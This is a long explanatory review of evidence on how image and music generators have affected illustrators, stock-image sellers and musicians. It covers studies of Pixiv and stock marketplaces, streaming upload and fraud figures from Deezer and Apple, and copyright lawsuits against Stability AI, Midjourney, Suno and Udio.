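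Asking people what they prefer may miss some of their response. MIT Media Lab's *What Listeners Feel vs. What They Say* describes a study in which human-composed music was better at producing the intended emotions, even when listeners said they preferred the AI music.

It would be more useful to know how people respond to the label on songs they can play or skip. Spotify has begun labelling AI-generated music, and Duke Today's *What Happens to Human Creativity in the Age of AI* (2026) describes students who are collecting data on whether artists' popularity changes after they receive the label. A drop in listeners could also come from changes in how Spotify recommends the songs, so the students will have to separate that effect from listeners' reactions to the label.

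### When musicians use AI for ideas

Labels can't explain every low rating. At Carnegie Mellon University, Jose Oros and colleagues asked 140 people with musical training to write a 15-second melody on a small keyboard. Some, chosen at random, could use Udio for inspiration, and the rest worked without AI. The university's *As AI-Generated Music Advances, Humans Still Lead in Creativity, CMU Research Finds* reports that the AI-assisted melodies were slower, had fewer notes and seemed less creative to a separate group of judges.

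The university's account does not mention whether the judges knew which melodies had involved AI, so a label effect could explain some of the gap in creativity. It could not explain the difference in speed or number of notes, which are properties of the melodies themselves. Perhaps listening to finished tracks left participants less time at the keyboard, or made them settle for a simpler idea. The result also comes from one short task with one tool, so it is weak evidence about musicians who have used Udio for months and no evidence about songs that Udio generates on its own.

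### What passing a blind test shows

Boden proposed in 2010 that a program would pass an artistic version of Alan Turing's test if people could not distinguish its work from a human's, or saw as much aesthetic value in it. *The Lovelace Test of Intelligence* (Gajewska, 2025) recounts this proposal and the disagreement over where to set the threshold. Turing predicted in 1950 that judges would eventually have no more than a 70% chance of identifying the machine correctly after five minutes of questions. Later writers have set the threshold at 50%, the rate expected from guessing. Alexander's participants averaged about 60%, so the AI pictures pass by Turing's figure but fail by the stricter one. Turing's test also let judges ask questions, which is not possible with a painting.

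Even clearly passing Boden's criteria shows only that a program can imitate human work well, since a good forgery would also pass. Figueiredo and colleagues note that in 1966 Michael Noll used a computer to imitate Mondrian's *Composition with Lines*, and people often could not tell which picture was Mondrian's. The computer's picture succeeded because it closely followed an existing one.

A blind test can penalise unusual work, because people compare it with what they expect human art to look like. Alexander's participants judged every Impressionist picture in his test to be human work except a village scene by Gauguin, which was the only one painted by a human. About 60% thought that Ingres's *The Apotheosis of Homer*, from 1827, was AI-generated. Alexander suspects that its Greek lettering misled them, because it looks like gibberish when read as English.

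Alexander thought one of the AI pictures was original, an odd bird of a kind he had never seen any human make. His test could not settle whether he was right, because participants only judged whether each picture was made by a human or AI. To find out, someone would have to compare the bird with earlier art, starting with the generator's training set.

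## 2022–2026: Effects on illustrators, photographers and image markets

An illustrator can lose viewers and customers to image generators even if everyone agrees that her work is better. Economists have mostly measured such losses using records from websites where people post and sell pictures. They found clear losses on a large site for anime drawings and on a marketplace for stock images. Surveys of artists' pay show no comparable fall, partly because they cover different people and different work.

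### Illustrators on Pixiv

Pixiv is a Japanese site for anime- and manga-style drawings and comics, with more than 100 million registered users. On 3 October 2022 the American company Anlatan launched the NovelAI image generator, which used Stable Diffusion and cost as little as $10 a month. It drew anime far better than existing generators. By November, about 22% of new illustrations on Pixiv were AI-generated, compared with 4% of new comics. A comic has to show the same character with the same hair and clothes in every panel, and generators in 2022 changed these details from one image to the next.

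Kim, Jin and Lee (2026), in *Does Generative AI Crowd Out Human Creators?*, used this gap to estimate how the launch affected illustrators. Uploads also change with the seasons and the site's popularity, so comparing illustrators' uploads before and after October 2022 would be misleading. They instead used difference-in-differences, which compares the change in one group with the change in another group that the event hardly affected.

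Suppose a group of illustrators posted 100 pictures a month before the launch and 81 after it, a fall of 19%, while a group of comic artists went from 50 to 45, a fall of 10%. Without the launch, the illustrators would probably have dropped to about 90. The estimated effect of the launch is the drop from 90 to 81, or 10%. This estimate is right only if the two groups would otherwise have changed in the same proportion. Nobody can check that directly, but Kim and colleagues found that uploads by illustrators and comic artists had moved together in the months before the launch.

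The study's actual estimate was a fall of 10.1%, based on about 670,000 illustrators and 60,000 comic artists who had posted on Pixiv before the launch. Fewer than 0.5% of them switched to posting mainly AI pictures, so the fall was almost entirely among people who kept drawing, though some may have used AI for sketches, which the data cannot show. Most of the AI pictures came from newcomers. Illustrators who joined Pixiv to post AI work uploaded about 15 pictures a month, compared with fewer than two for established illustrators.

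Uploads fell by 14.3% among commercial illustrators, who mostly linked their posts to sites where they sold subscriptions or books, and by 9.4% among other illustrators. This difference is less certain than the overall result because it was only marginally statistically significant and is partly due to a change in the comparison group. After the launch, commercial comic artists increased their uploads by about 12% relative to other comic artists, which makes the commercial illustrators' decline look larger.

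The effect also depended on how much people had been posting. The most prolific 1% of illustrators cut their uploads by about 15%, while the least active half increased theirs by about 7%. Kim and colleagues speculate that AI may have helped less experienced people with sketches and details. They also think earlier studies, which found falls of 21 to 38%, overstated the average effect because they followed popular artists and photographers whose work editors had selected.

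These results cover only the six months after the launch. The team stopped at March 2023 because Pixiv restricted bulk uploads and changed how it filtered AI pictures that May. The comparison would be hard to repeat now, since image models can keep a character consistent from one picture to the next and comic artists are less protected than they were.

### Fewer bookmarks, more competition

Kim and colleagues found two reasons why people who did not use AI would post less. One was that viewers paid less attention to each picture. Pixiv users bookmark pictures they like, and after the launch the number of new bookmarks per illustration fell by 28.5 to 32.4% relative to comics. This matters to people who make a living from their drawings by turning viewers into subscribers. The estimated fall could be a little too large, since any viewers who moved from illustrations to comics would lower one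 count and raise the other.

The other reason was direct competition. Most pictures on Pixiv are fan art for a franchise such as *Pokémon* or the video game *Genshin Impact*, and AI users flooded some franchises much more than others. For each franchise, the team took the number of AI illustrations newcomers posted per month after the launch and divided it by the number of illustrations posted per month before it. A franchise with 1,000 illustrations a month before the launch and 400 AI illustrations a month from newcomers afterward would score 0.4.

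Illustrators did worse where this score was higher. A franchise with a score of 0.5 is estimated to have lost about 45% more of its bookmarks per picture, and about 7% more of its uploads, than one with a score of 0. The link with bookmarks was highly statistically significant, but the link with uploads fell just short of the usual threshold. AI users may have chosen franchises for reasons that also affected human artists, such as a change in popularity, but comparing illustrators with comic artists from the same franchise removes much of that problem.

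Some illustrators tried to avoid competing with AI images. The 15% whose usual tags were most popular with AI users had put tags heavily used for AI images on about a fifth of their work, and they cut that share by about two percentage points. Those in the most crowded franchises began to draw characters from more franchises. Someone who had drawn only *Pokémon* characters might add *Naruto*, so that AI pictures were less likely to swamp all their work.

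### Stock images

Pixiv's viewers mostly look at images for free, but Goldberg and Lam (2025), in *Generative AI in Equilibrium*, studied paying customers on one of the largest marketplaces for stock images, the ready-made pictures that journalists and businesses license. In December 2022 the marketplace began to accept AI-generated images if sellers labelled them, but it banned those featuring real brands because of copyright concerns. Goldberg and Lam treated each search term as a small market and used brand names like Starbucks as a comparison group for terms like "tennis ball".

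The sample had about 3.3 million images by 62,000 sellers, most of whom were probably individual artists. The table shows the monthly changes in the markets that allowed AI, relative to the brand markets.

| Measure | Change |
|---|---|
| New images | +78% |
| Active sellers | +88% |
| Active sellers who did not use AI | −23% |
| Sales | +39% |
| Variety of images | +28 to 35% |

Sales grew much less than the supply of images, so the average new image became less likely to sell, by about a fifth if sales are divided by the number of images. Sellers cannot make up for this by charging more, because the marketplace sets one price for everything. The artist receives a third of that price, or about $1 per image on a plan that costs $30 a month for ten images. An artist who can make hundreds of pictures with AI may still earn more overall. A photographer who has to travel and hire models can't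 easily produce that many, and sales of non-AI images fell substantially.

Buyers benefited from the change. They had more images to choose from, and a program that predicted sales from an image's features rated the new images about 2% better. The remaining human work also improved, which suggests that weaker sellers left. "The good ones stay and the bad ones leave," Goldberg says in Stanford's account of the study, Waikar (2025), *When AI-Generated Art Enters the Market, Consumers Win — and Artists Lose*. But the program was trained on sales from before AI arrived, so it measured how well images fitted existing demand. It would not necessarily rate a photographer's work highly if that work was new in kind.

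Losses were worst in markets for pictures of objects and scenery. Markets for pictures of people lost less, perhaps because the marketplace requires a signed release for anyone recognisable, which is awkward to get for an AI-generated face. AI images took over small, specialised markets almost completely.

The two groups of markets were not very alike before the change, which weakens the comparison. Buyers had licensed 82% of new images in the brand markets but only 24% in the others. Human sellers may also have moved into the brand markets to escape the competition, which would exaggerate the fall in the markets they left.

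### Buyers who hold back

AI products do not always sell well. CGTrader, a marketplace for three-dimensional models, began accepting AI-made ones in 2025. Rogelberg (2026), in *‘Buyers aren’t yet opening their wallets’*, reports the company's figures for June 2025 to May 2026. AI-made models made up one in six models on the site, but only 2.6% of sales and $1 of every $90 in revenue. The sales and revenue shares imply that the average AI-made model sold for about 40% of the price of the average human-made one.

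Only 5% of customers had tried an AI model and found that it worked well, while 20% had tried one and found it inadequate. The chief executive, Dalia Lasaite, says that buyers don't object to AI but want high quality. That seems plausible, because architects and game designers have to build on a 3D model and deal with its hidden faults, whereas a stock photograph only has to look right next to an article.

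These are the company's own figures, with no comparison group. If "one in six" refers to recent uploads, comparing it with sales from a catalogue of two million models built up over many years is also unfair. Still, the gap is so large that this could hardly explain all of it.

### Jobs and pay

Evidence about paid work comes partly from websites where clients hire freelancers. Demirci, Hannane and Zhu found that clients posted 17% fewer image-creation jobs after the first popular image generators appeared, relative to kinds of work that AI could do less easily. Hui and colleagues found that freelancers in occupations exposed to AI got fewer jobs and earned less after ChatGPT came out, and that image generators had similar effects. A strong record on the site did not protect freelancers from these losses.

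In research published in 2026, the economist Christos Makridis studied artistic occupations as a whole, using employers' payroll figures and household surveys that include the self-employed. He used difference-in-differences to compare occupations more exposed to AI with less exposed ones from late 2022. He found no clear fall in earnings, and some estimates were slightly positive. The employment results were mixed, with some pointing to weaker growth in the more exposed occupations.

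This does not contradict the other studies as much as it seems to. One reason is that Makridis measured exposure with an index of how many of an occupation's tasks a large language model could do or help with, which suits writers better than illustrators. Suppose illustrators' pay fell by 10%, but the index ranked them among the less exposed occupations. Their loss would lower the comparison group's average and make the exposed group look better off. An index built around image generators might give a different result.

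The studies also cover different people. Only about 2% of the established illustrators on Pixiv were commercial by Kim and colleagues' definition, and the typical established illustrator posted one picture a month. Many would never appear as artists in a wage survey. Clients on freelance sites buy small, separate jobs, which are easy to try with a generator. A company with a staff designer is more likely to change the designer's work or not hire another. Average pay can even rise when the lowest earners quit, just as average quality rose on the stock image site when weaker sellers left.

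None of this is reassuring for people who used to live on small commissions. But the 17% fall in job posts is a poor measure of how artists' incomes changed in general, and steady average pay can't reliably show how freelance illustrators fared.

The work itself seems to have changed. In Makridis's data, hours responded to AI more clearly than pay did, which may mean that people were experimenting and revising more without earning more. Artists who used AI at work used it mainly for ideas, drafts, learning and routine tasks, and less for the finished piece. Frequent users reported both more job satisfaction and more burnout. Most of that pattern disappeared when Makridis followed the same individuals over time, so frequent users probably already differed from other people or had more demanding jobs.

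Zhou and Lee's finding that artists who adopted AI became more productive is consistent with the evidence from Pixiv. Adopters can gain while other artists lose viewers, and nearly all the established artists on Pixiv kept working without AI.

### Who can own an AI picture

Copyright law also affects what people can sell. It lets an owner stop others from copying a picture, but in the United States only works with a human author qualify. The computer scientist Stephen Thaler challenged this rule by trying to register a picture with his own program as the author. The Copyright Office refused, and the courts upheld the refusal in *Thaler v. Perlmutter*. *AI Copyright Law Shifts With Rulings and Settlements* (Mills, 2026) reports that the Supreme Court declined to hear the case in March 2026.

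Thaler's case was extreme because he named no human author, whereas most people who use a generator want to be the author themselves. The Copyright Office concluded in a January 2025 report that prompts alone do not give a person enough control over the result to be its author, at least with the generators then available. People can still hold copyright in what they add, such as retouching, a drawing of their own that remains visible in the output, or their arrangement of several pictures. The Office had already applied this approach in 2023 to the comic book *Zarya of the Dawn*, whose author, Kris Kashtanova, kept the copyright in the text and the arrangement but not in the individual Midjourney pictures.

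This reasoning depends on how well a person can control a generator. Someone who now corrects a picture layer by layer has a better argument for copyright than Jason Allen had, although the US Copyright Office could answer that each correction is just another prompt.

A seller can charge for a purely AI-generated picture but cannot use copyright to stop others from reusing it. A magazine that needs a picture for one article may not care. A company that wants a mascot nobody else can use has a good reason to pay an illustrator to draw it, or at least to rework a generated version. Buyers in the stock image study licensed many AI images, which suggests that the need for exclusive rights varies widely. Goldberg and Lam think such a marketplace mainly offers reliable sourcing and clear rights. It can assure buyers that an image is safe to use without promising that nobody else will have it.

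### Lawsuits over training images

Artists and picture agencies also argue that developers needed permission to train on their work. American developers mostly reply that training is fair use, an exception that allows some copying without permission. Courts weigh four factors:

- the purpose of the copying
- the nature of the original work
- how much of it the copier took
- the effect on the market for the original

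The economic studies bear on the last of these. Goldberg and Lam found that buyers treat AI images as substitutes for human ones, which supports the artists' case. They also found that AI images differ in substance from the originals and add variety, which supports the developers' case. Their results do not show that training on a particular photograph reduced its sales. Economists can't settle the legal question of whether competition from many new pictures counts as harm to the originals.

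In September 2026 a US appeals court upheld a finding that an AI company's copying of material from the publisher Thomson Reuters to build training data was not fair use, according to Music Business Worldwide's *US appeals court rejects ‘fair use’ defense over AI training* (2026). The case was about a legal research tool, and the company competed directly with Thomson Reuters, so the ruling's effect on image generators is uncertain.

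No American court has yet decided the question for an image generator. In the oldest class action, *Andersen v. Stability AI*, filed in January 2023, the cartoonist Sarah Andersen and other artists are suing Stability AI, Midjourney, Runway and the art-sharing site DeviantArt. In August 2024 Judge William Orrick let their main copyright claims go ahead. The artists argue, among other things, that distributing the model amounts to distributing their pictures. According to the law journal JIPEL, Orrick noted that this depends on whether the model contains the pictures in some form.

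Research on memorisation could help both sides of the lawsuit. Copies of pictures have been extracted from Stable Diffusion, so the model must hold some pictures in a recoverable form. But so few were extracted that it may be hard to argue that the model contains the work of every artist who is suing.

Judge Orrick had planned a trial for September 2026, but PayAuthors' *Judge Orrick pushes the class certification and summary judgment hearing* (2026) reports that there is now no trial date. He will hear arguments on 29 September 2027 about whether the artists can sue on behalf of others and whether he can decide the case without a trial. The article quotes him as writing, "I do not expect to grant any further continuances."

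The picture agency Getty Images is suing Stability AI in the United States and Britain. Getty says Stability copied more than 12 million of its photographs, according to Bloomberg Law's *Getty’s AI Copyright Suit Survives Stability’s Bid for Dismissal* (2026). Its evidence includes Stable Diffusion pictures with a distorted version of Getty's watermark. Judge Trina Thompson of the US District Court for the Northern District of California accepted that such pictures might confuse customers and let Getty's trademark claims proceed (*Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants’ Motion to Dismiss*, 2026). She dismissed one of seven claims, under a law against false copyright information, because Getty had not shown that Stability meant the watermarks to help or hide copying. Getty seemed to describe them in its own complaint as a by-product of memorisation.

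Stability had not asked Judge Thompson to dismiss the copyright claim itself, so her order does not show what she thinks of it. ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Judge Thompson sets scheduling order in Getty Images v. Stability AI* (2025) reports a jury trial date of January 2028.

Getty's copyright claims against Stability AI largely failed in Britain. Getty withdrew its claim about training during the trial because it had no evidence that Stability had trained the model there (Tobitt, 2025). It still argued that the finished model was an "infringing copy" that Stability had imported. The High Court rejected this argument in *Getty Images v Stability AI* in November 2025 because the model's weights had never contained or stored copies of Getty's photographs (Adde, 2026). The court did find Stability liable for trademark infringement in some of the model's output.

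Getty got permission to appeal on the meaning of "infringing copy", and Pinsent Masons' *Why Getty’s appeal won’t address all UK AI copyright questions* reported that the hearing was due in November 2026. A win for Getty would make it riskier to offer a model in Britain after training it elsewhere, but the appeal cannot decide whether training in Britain is lawful, because Getty dropped that claim.

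Midjourney faces a separate suit from Disney, Universal, Warner Bros. and other studios. PayAuthors' *Magistrate judge approves a protocol* (2026) describes an order of 29 September that requires the company to copy all the images and video it used to train versions 4 to 8 into storage that the studios' lawyers control. Outsiders have rarely had access to a commercial generator's full training set, so the lawyers may learn directly what researchers have had to infer from the output.

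EVOX Productions, which licenses photographs of cars, is suing Stability AI, Runway, DeviantArt and the model-sharing site Hugging Face over about 104,000 of its pictures. In October the first three asked the court to dismiss the case, arguing among other things that the generated pictures copy only a photographic "look", according to PayAuthors' *Stability AI, Runway and DeviantArt move to dismiss EVOX's car-photo suit* (2026). American copyright protects particular pictures and not a general style, so this argument could succeed even if the court decides that training needed permission. An illustrator whose style a generator imitates has the same difficulty. If she won a claim over training, she might be paid for the copying, but a developer could still train a model on pictures licensed from other people and sell it in competition with her.

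## 2024–2026: Effects on musicians and streaming

Buyers of stock images took to AI pictures quickly, but AI songs have drawn few listeners, even though streaming services receive them in large numbers. The French service Deezer received nearly 90,000 fully AI-generated tracks a day in June 2026. On the busiest days they made up more than half of the service's new music, but they account for only 1 to 3% of plays, and most of those plays come from bots. Fraud has been the main problem for musicians' royalties so far. Record companies have also sued the makers of song generators over the recordings used to train them.

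### How fast the uploads grew

When Deezer began using its AI-music detector in January 2025, it found about 10,000 fully AI-generated tracks a day. Music Business Worldwide lists most of the later figures up to April 2026. The shares come from Deezer's releases and from reports by Music Business Worldwide (*Nearly a third of all tracks uploaded to Deezer*), WIPO (the UN agency for intellectual property) and Music In Africa (*Deezer ramps up fight against AI music fraud*). The last column is calculated from the other two.

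| Date | AI tracks a day | Share of new tracks | Other tracks a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | 20,000 | 18% | about 90,000 |
| September 2025 | 30,000 | 28% | about 75,000 |
| November 2025 | 50,000 | 34% | about 95,000 |
| January 2026 | 60,000 | 39% | about 95,000 |
| April 2026 | 75,000 | 44% | about 95,000 |
| June 2026 | 90,000 | over 50% on peak days | about 90,000 |

Uploads of other music to Deezer have hardly changed, so AI tracks have added to ordinary releases rather than replaced them. On Pixiv, established illustrators posted less after AI pictures began to appear in large numbers. Deezer's totals don't track individual musicians, so established musicians could also be releasing less without the totals showing it.

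The growth in listening to AI music is much less clear than the growth in uploads. In September 2025, AI tracks had about 0.5% of plays on Deezer, and up to 70% of those plays were fraudulent, which leaves about 0.15% from real listeners. Deezer's *AI music has surpassed 50% of new music uploads* (2026) puts AI tracks at 1 to 3% of plays, with up to 85% of them fraudulent in 2025. On those figures, real listeners' plays of AI tracks make up 0.15 to 0.45% of all plays. That share may have tripled, as uploads did, or it may not have grown at all. Deezer also keeps AI tracks out of its recommendations and playlists, which reduces their plays.

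In January 2026 Deezer began selling its detector to other companies, so it now has more to gain from striking numbers. The software looks for inaudible traces that each generator leaves in its recordings. Deezer says the software misses about 2 in every 1,000 AI tracks and wrongly flags fewer than 1 in 10,000 human ones. At June's volumes, that would mean about 180 missed tracks and fewer than ten false alarms a day. *AI music toggle lets users filter content* (Wendel, 2026) gives a company total of 42 million AI tracks detected between January 2025 and August 2026, which is hard to reconcile with Deezer's other figures. Deezer counted 13.4 million in 2025, and even 90,000 a day for the next eight months would bring the total to about 35 million. Perhaps the larger figure includes older tracks that Deezer scanned later.

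Apple's figures are a fairly independent check on Deezer's, because Apple built its own detector. In April 2026, Oliver Schusser, who runs Apple Music, said that more than a third of the tracks it received were entirely AI-generated but made up less than 0.5% of listening, AppleInsider reported. Both numbers are close to Deezer's. According to AppleMagazine, which cites Billboard, 65% of the AI songs on Apple Music had never been played.

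*Spotify’s war on AI slop has already wiped tens of millions* (McNeal, 2026) reports that Spotify has deleted more than 75 million spam tracks and kept another 50 million out of its recommendations. These numbers are harder to compare because spam can be made without AI, and they do not show the AI share of uploads or plays.

### How streaming fraud pays

Spotify, Apple Music and several other services use what Michigan Public's *AI music is flooding streaming platforms* (2026) calls a pro rata model. Each service puts royalty money into a common pool and divides it according to each artist's share of all plays. A subscriber pays the same fee for ten plays a month as for ten thousand, so extra plays don't enlarge the pool, and fake plays take money from other artists.

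Apple excluded about two billion fraudulent plays in 2025, worth some $17 million in royalties, according to Ross (2026), in *Apple Music says it demonetised two billion "fraudulent" music streams last year*. At that rate, about 0.85 cents per play, a fraudster's $11-a-month account playing three-minute songs day and night would earn $122 from 14,400 plays in 30 days.

Streaming fraudsters are less likely to raise suspicion if they play 10,000 songs 100 times each than if they play one unknown song a million times. AI generators made it cheap to produce that many songs. The Next Web (2026) mentions an American who pleaded guilty to an $8 million fraud of this kind.

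The cost to an honest musician depends on how much of the fraud the service catches. In a pool of $1 million and 100 million plays, Deezer's highest figures would mean 3 million plays of AI tracks, 2.55 million of them by bots. If the service pays for every play, a musician with one million plays gets 1% of the pool, or $10,000. If it catches all the bots, only 97.45 million plays count, and the musician gets $10,262. With no AI music at all, the musician would get $10,309. The AI tracks therefore cost the musician 3% of that income if the service catches none of the bots and about 0.5% if it catches them all.

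Most fraud on Deezer does not involve AI music. Fraudulent plays made up 8% of all plays there in 2025. Fraudulent plays of AI tracks made up at most 2.55% of all plays, or about a third of the fraud. Apple says manipulated plays are less than 0.5% of its total, according to Music In Africa's *Apple Music outlines AI measures in industry letter*. Apple Music has no free tier, so fake accounts cost more there, but outsiders can't tell whether it has less fraud than Deezer or detects less of it.

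Services also penalize the suppliers. Music In Africa's *Apple Music flags 2 billion fraudulent streams amid AI audio surge* reports that Apple has deducted 5 to 25% of the royalties involved since 2022, and Schusser credits the penalty with a 60% fall in fraud. According to Apple's *Measuring Impact*, the company removes an AI-generated song when most of its plays are fake, after a person reviews the case.

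### AI acts with real audiences

A few AI acts have attracted substantial attention. In the summer of 2025, the Velvet Sundown, an AI-generated rock band, passed a million monthly listeners on Spotify. Its creators distributed AI-generated photographs of the imaginary musicians (Fortune, 2026), and its biography contained a made-up quotation from Billboard. *The Canary in the Coal Mine* (2025), a Duke University paper, compares the band's rise over a few weeks with the six months to a year that human artists often need to see results on Spotify.

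Two other acts reached Billboard's American charts that autumn. Xania Monet is a fictional singer created by Telisha Jones, a Mississippi poet who writes the lyrics and uses Suno for the music. Monet appeared on a chart of R&B radio play. Breaking Rust's "Walk My Walk" reached number one on the country downloads chart, where a few thousand sales can be enough to take the top spot because so few people still buy downloads.

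Chart companies have responded differently to AI music. In January 2026 the organisers of Sweden's official chart excluded a song by an act called Jacub because it was mainly AI-generated, although it had been among the most played on Spotify there. Billboard uses Deezer's detector to identify AI-generated songs on its charts. The American producer Jimmy Jam wants AI music to have its own Billboard chart.

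Streaming services differ even more. Houghton's *Spotify Excludes 50M AI Slop Tracks from Recommendations* (2026) and Paste's *Over half of new Deezer uploads are AI-generated* describe most of the rules in this table.

| Service | Treatment of fully AI-generated music |
|---|---|
| Bandcamp | Bans it |
| Tidal | Pays no royalties for it |
| Deezer | Labels it, keeps it out of recommendations, and deletes tracks that fraudsters use or that nobody plays for six months |
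| Apple Music | Requires suppliers to declare it, and deletes songs with mostly fake plays |
| Spotify | Labels invented artists and keeps them out of recommendations, but pays royalties on genuine plays |

In October 2026 Deezer also announced a setting that removes AI-generated tracks, albums and artists from a user's search results, and promised to release it before the end of the year. Spotify introduced its "AI Persona" label in August, and applies it to artist profiles rather than individual songs. Human musicians who use AI can keep a verified profile and disclose the use in a song's credits. Spotify relies partly on suppliers to declare their use of AI, which fraudsters have little reason to do.

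Alston (2026) reports in *Apple Music Introducing 'Made With AI' Labels for AI-Generated Tracks* that Apple plans a visible "Made With AI" label for late 2026. Alston also describes a voluntary scheme that record-industry groups proposed in July, with separate labels for "AI-Generated" and "AI-Assisted" recordings. An AI-Assisted recording must have human lead vocals and people playing the main instruments. Xania Monet's songs would not qualify as AI-Assisted, even though Jones writes the words.

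### The forecast of a 25% loss

The most quoted estimate of the damage comes from CISAC, the international confederation of societies that collect royalties for songwriters and other creators. In a December 2024 study, CISAC and the consultancy PMP Strategy forecast that nearly 25% of music creators' revenue would be at risk by 2028, or as much as €4 billion that year. They expected AI music to take about 20% of streaming services' revenue and about 60% of the revenue of music libraries, which license background music for films, advertisements and videos.

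CISAC campaigns for stronger legal protection, and its members would be among the losers. Deezer took part in the study and quotes it in the same press releases that advertise its detector. These interests are no reason to dismiss the forecast, and its figures can now be partly tested.

The streaming forecast looks far too high at present. Plays of AI music by real listeners make up at most 0.45% of plays on Deezer, and that share would have to grow more than fortyfold in two years to reach 20%. Deezer says its own measures have kept the overall effect on human artists' royalties on its service "minimal". A service that detects less fraud would pass more of the cost on to musicians, but Apple's listening figures don't suggest a 20% share either.

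The part about library music is harder to dismiss, because someone who needs two minutes of calm piano under a cookery video seldom cares who plays it. Stock images serve a similar purpose, and many sellers who worked without AI left the marketplace that Goldberg and Lam studied. If library music follows the same course, composers could lose a lot of income, and the loss would not appear in Deezer's or Apple's streaming statistics.

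### Suits, settlements and licences

In June 2024 the three largest record companies, Universal, Sony and Warner, sued Suno in Massachusetts and Udio in New York for copying their recordings to train AI models. Universal settled with Udio in October 2025, and Warner settled with both companies that November. Each settlement included a licence for future products. Udio stopped letting users download their songs, so they cannot upload them to streaming services. Suno later developed its v6 models with Warner, BMG and the French company Believe.

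Universal and Sony have not settled with Suno. Nine days after v6 appeared, they filed a second suit over 60,202 more recordings because the judge would not let them add these to the first case (PayAuthors, *Universal and Sony labels file a second suit against Suno*, 2026). They say Suno found a roundabout way to train the new models on unlicensed music (Campbell, *Sony Music and UMG say Suno's new models still violates their copyright*, 2026). The labels are asking for up to $150,000 per recording (Le Fil IA, *Suno veut faire la paix avec l’industrie musicale*, 2026). That rate would come to $84 million for the roughly 560 recordings in the first case and about $9 billion for those in the second. Courts rarely award the maximum, but a threat of that size makes a settlement more attractive to Suno.

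Suno admits much of what the labels say it did. PayAuthors' *Suno's answer to the labels' second suit* (2026) reports that the company trained its models on millions of recordings and took audio from YouTube with a downloading program. Suno argues that this was fair use. On 30 October it asked the court to pause the second suit until a ruling on fair use in the first, according to PayAuthors' *Suno asks the court to pause the labels' second suit* (2026). Observers had expected that ruling in the summer.

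Both sides can argue that the effect on the market, one of the four fair-use factors, favours them. Suno can point out that hardly anyone listens to AI tracks on streaming services. The labels can answer that Warner's licence proves there is a market for training material, and that copying without paying destroys it. They also accuse Suno of bypassing YouTube's protection against downloading, and Suno might still face that claim even if it wins on fair use.

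Sony's case against Udio was still open in June 2026. Law360's *Sony Lobs Another Copyright Suit Against AI Music Generator* reports that Sony has since filed another suit in New York, after a judge refused to let it expand the first. The defendant is almost certainly Udio.

Musicians do not necessarily share in the money labels receive from AI settlements. The American Federation of Musicians, a union, is suing Warner and Universal over those proceeds, according to Tech Times' *Musicians Sue Warner and Universal Over AI Settlement Money* (2026). The singer-songwriter Jason Isbell and several colleagues have also proposed a class action accusing Suno of exploiting musicians' identities, according to Law360's *Jason Isbell Says Suno Exploits Identities Like 'The Borg'*.

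In Germany, GEMA, which collects royalties for songwriters, has sued over melodies and lyrics instead of recordings. In November 2025 a Munich court ruled for GEMA against OpenAI over nine German songs whose lyrics ChatGPT could reproduce, holding that lyrics a model has memorised are copies inside the model. A week earlier, the High Court in London had reached nearly the opposite conclusion about Stable Diffusion in Getty's case. GEMA's second suit, against Suno, concerns generated songs that resemble hits such as "Daddy Cool" and "Forever Young". *Universal Music und Sony Music klagen auch gegen neues Suno-Modell* (Schwarzkopp, 2026) reports that a Munich court has ruled on that suit too, and that Suno disagrees with the judgment and is considering an appeal.

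### What listeners say and what they have saved

The public is more pessimistic about AI music than the listening data would suggest. In November 2026 Deezer published a second Ipsos survey, the same size as the previous year's, which had included the 97% listening test. In the new survey, 69% of respondents saw fully AI-generated music as a threat to the livelihoods of current and future artists, and 67% thought AI could lead to a loss of creativity in music production. Sixty per cent wanted fully AI-generated tracks kept out of the main charts, up from 52% the year before.

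The change was sharpest in the United States, where the share who considered AI a valuable tool for musicians fell by 17 points to 37%, compared with 61% in Brazil. Forty-five per cent of respondents would accept a favourite artist using AI to produce, mix or master a track, while 54% would not accept one using it to create a whole track with little human involvement. NPR's *Spotify will now label AI creators posing as human artists* (2026) reports that a separate study by the data company Luminate found interest in AI music falling, especially among young people.

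These answers reflect people's fears, and most respondents have no way of knowing what musicians earn. In the same survey, 74% of streaming users thought their playlists contained no fully AI-generated music. Deezer then checked the playlists of more than 53,000 people who had joined from other services in October, and nearly 57% of them had at least one such track.

The two groups consist of different people, so the gap is only a rough measure of how many listeners are mistaken. The 57% figure is also consistent with AI music being a small share of their playlists. If everyone had 500 saved tracks, and one track in 600 was AI-generated, about 57% of people would have at least one.
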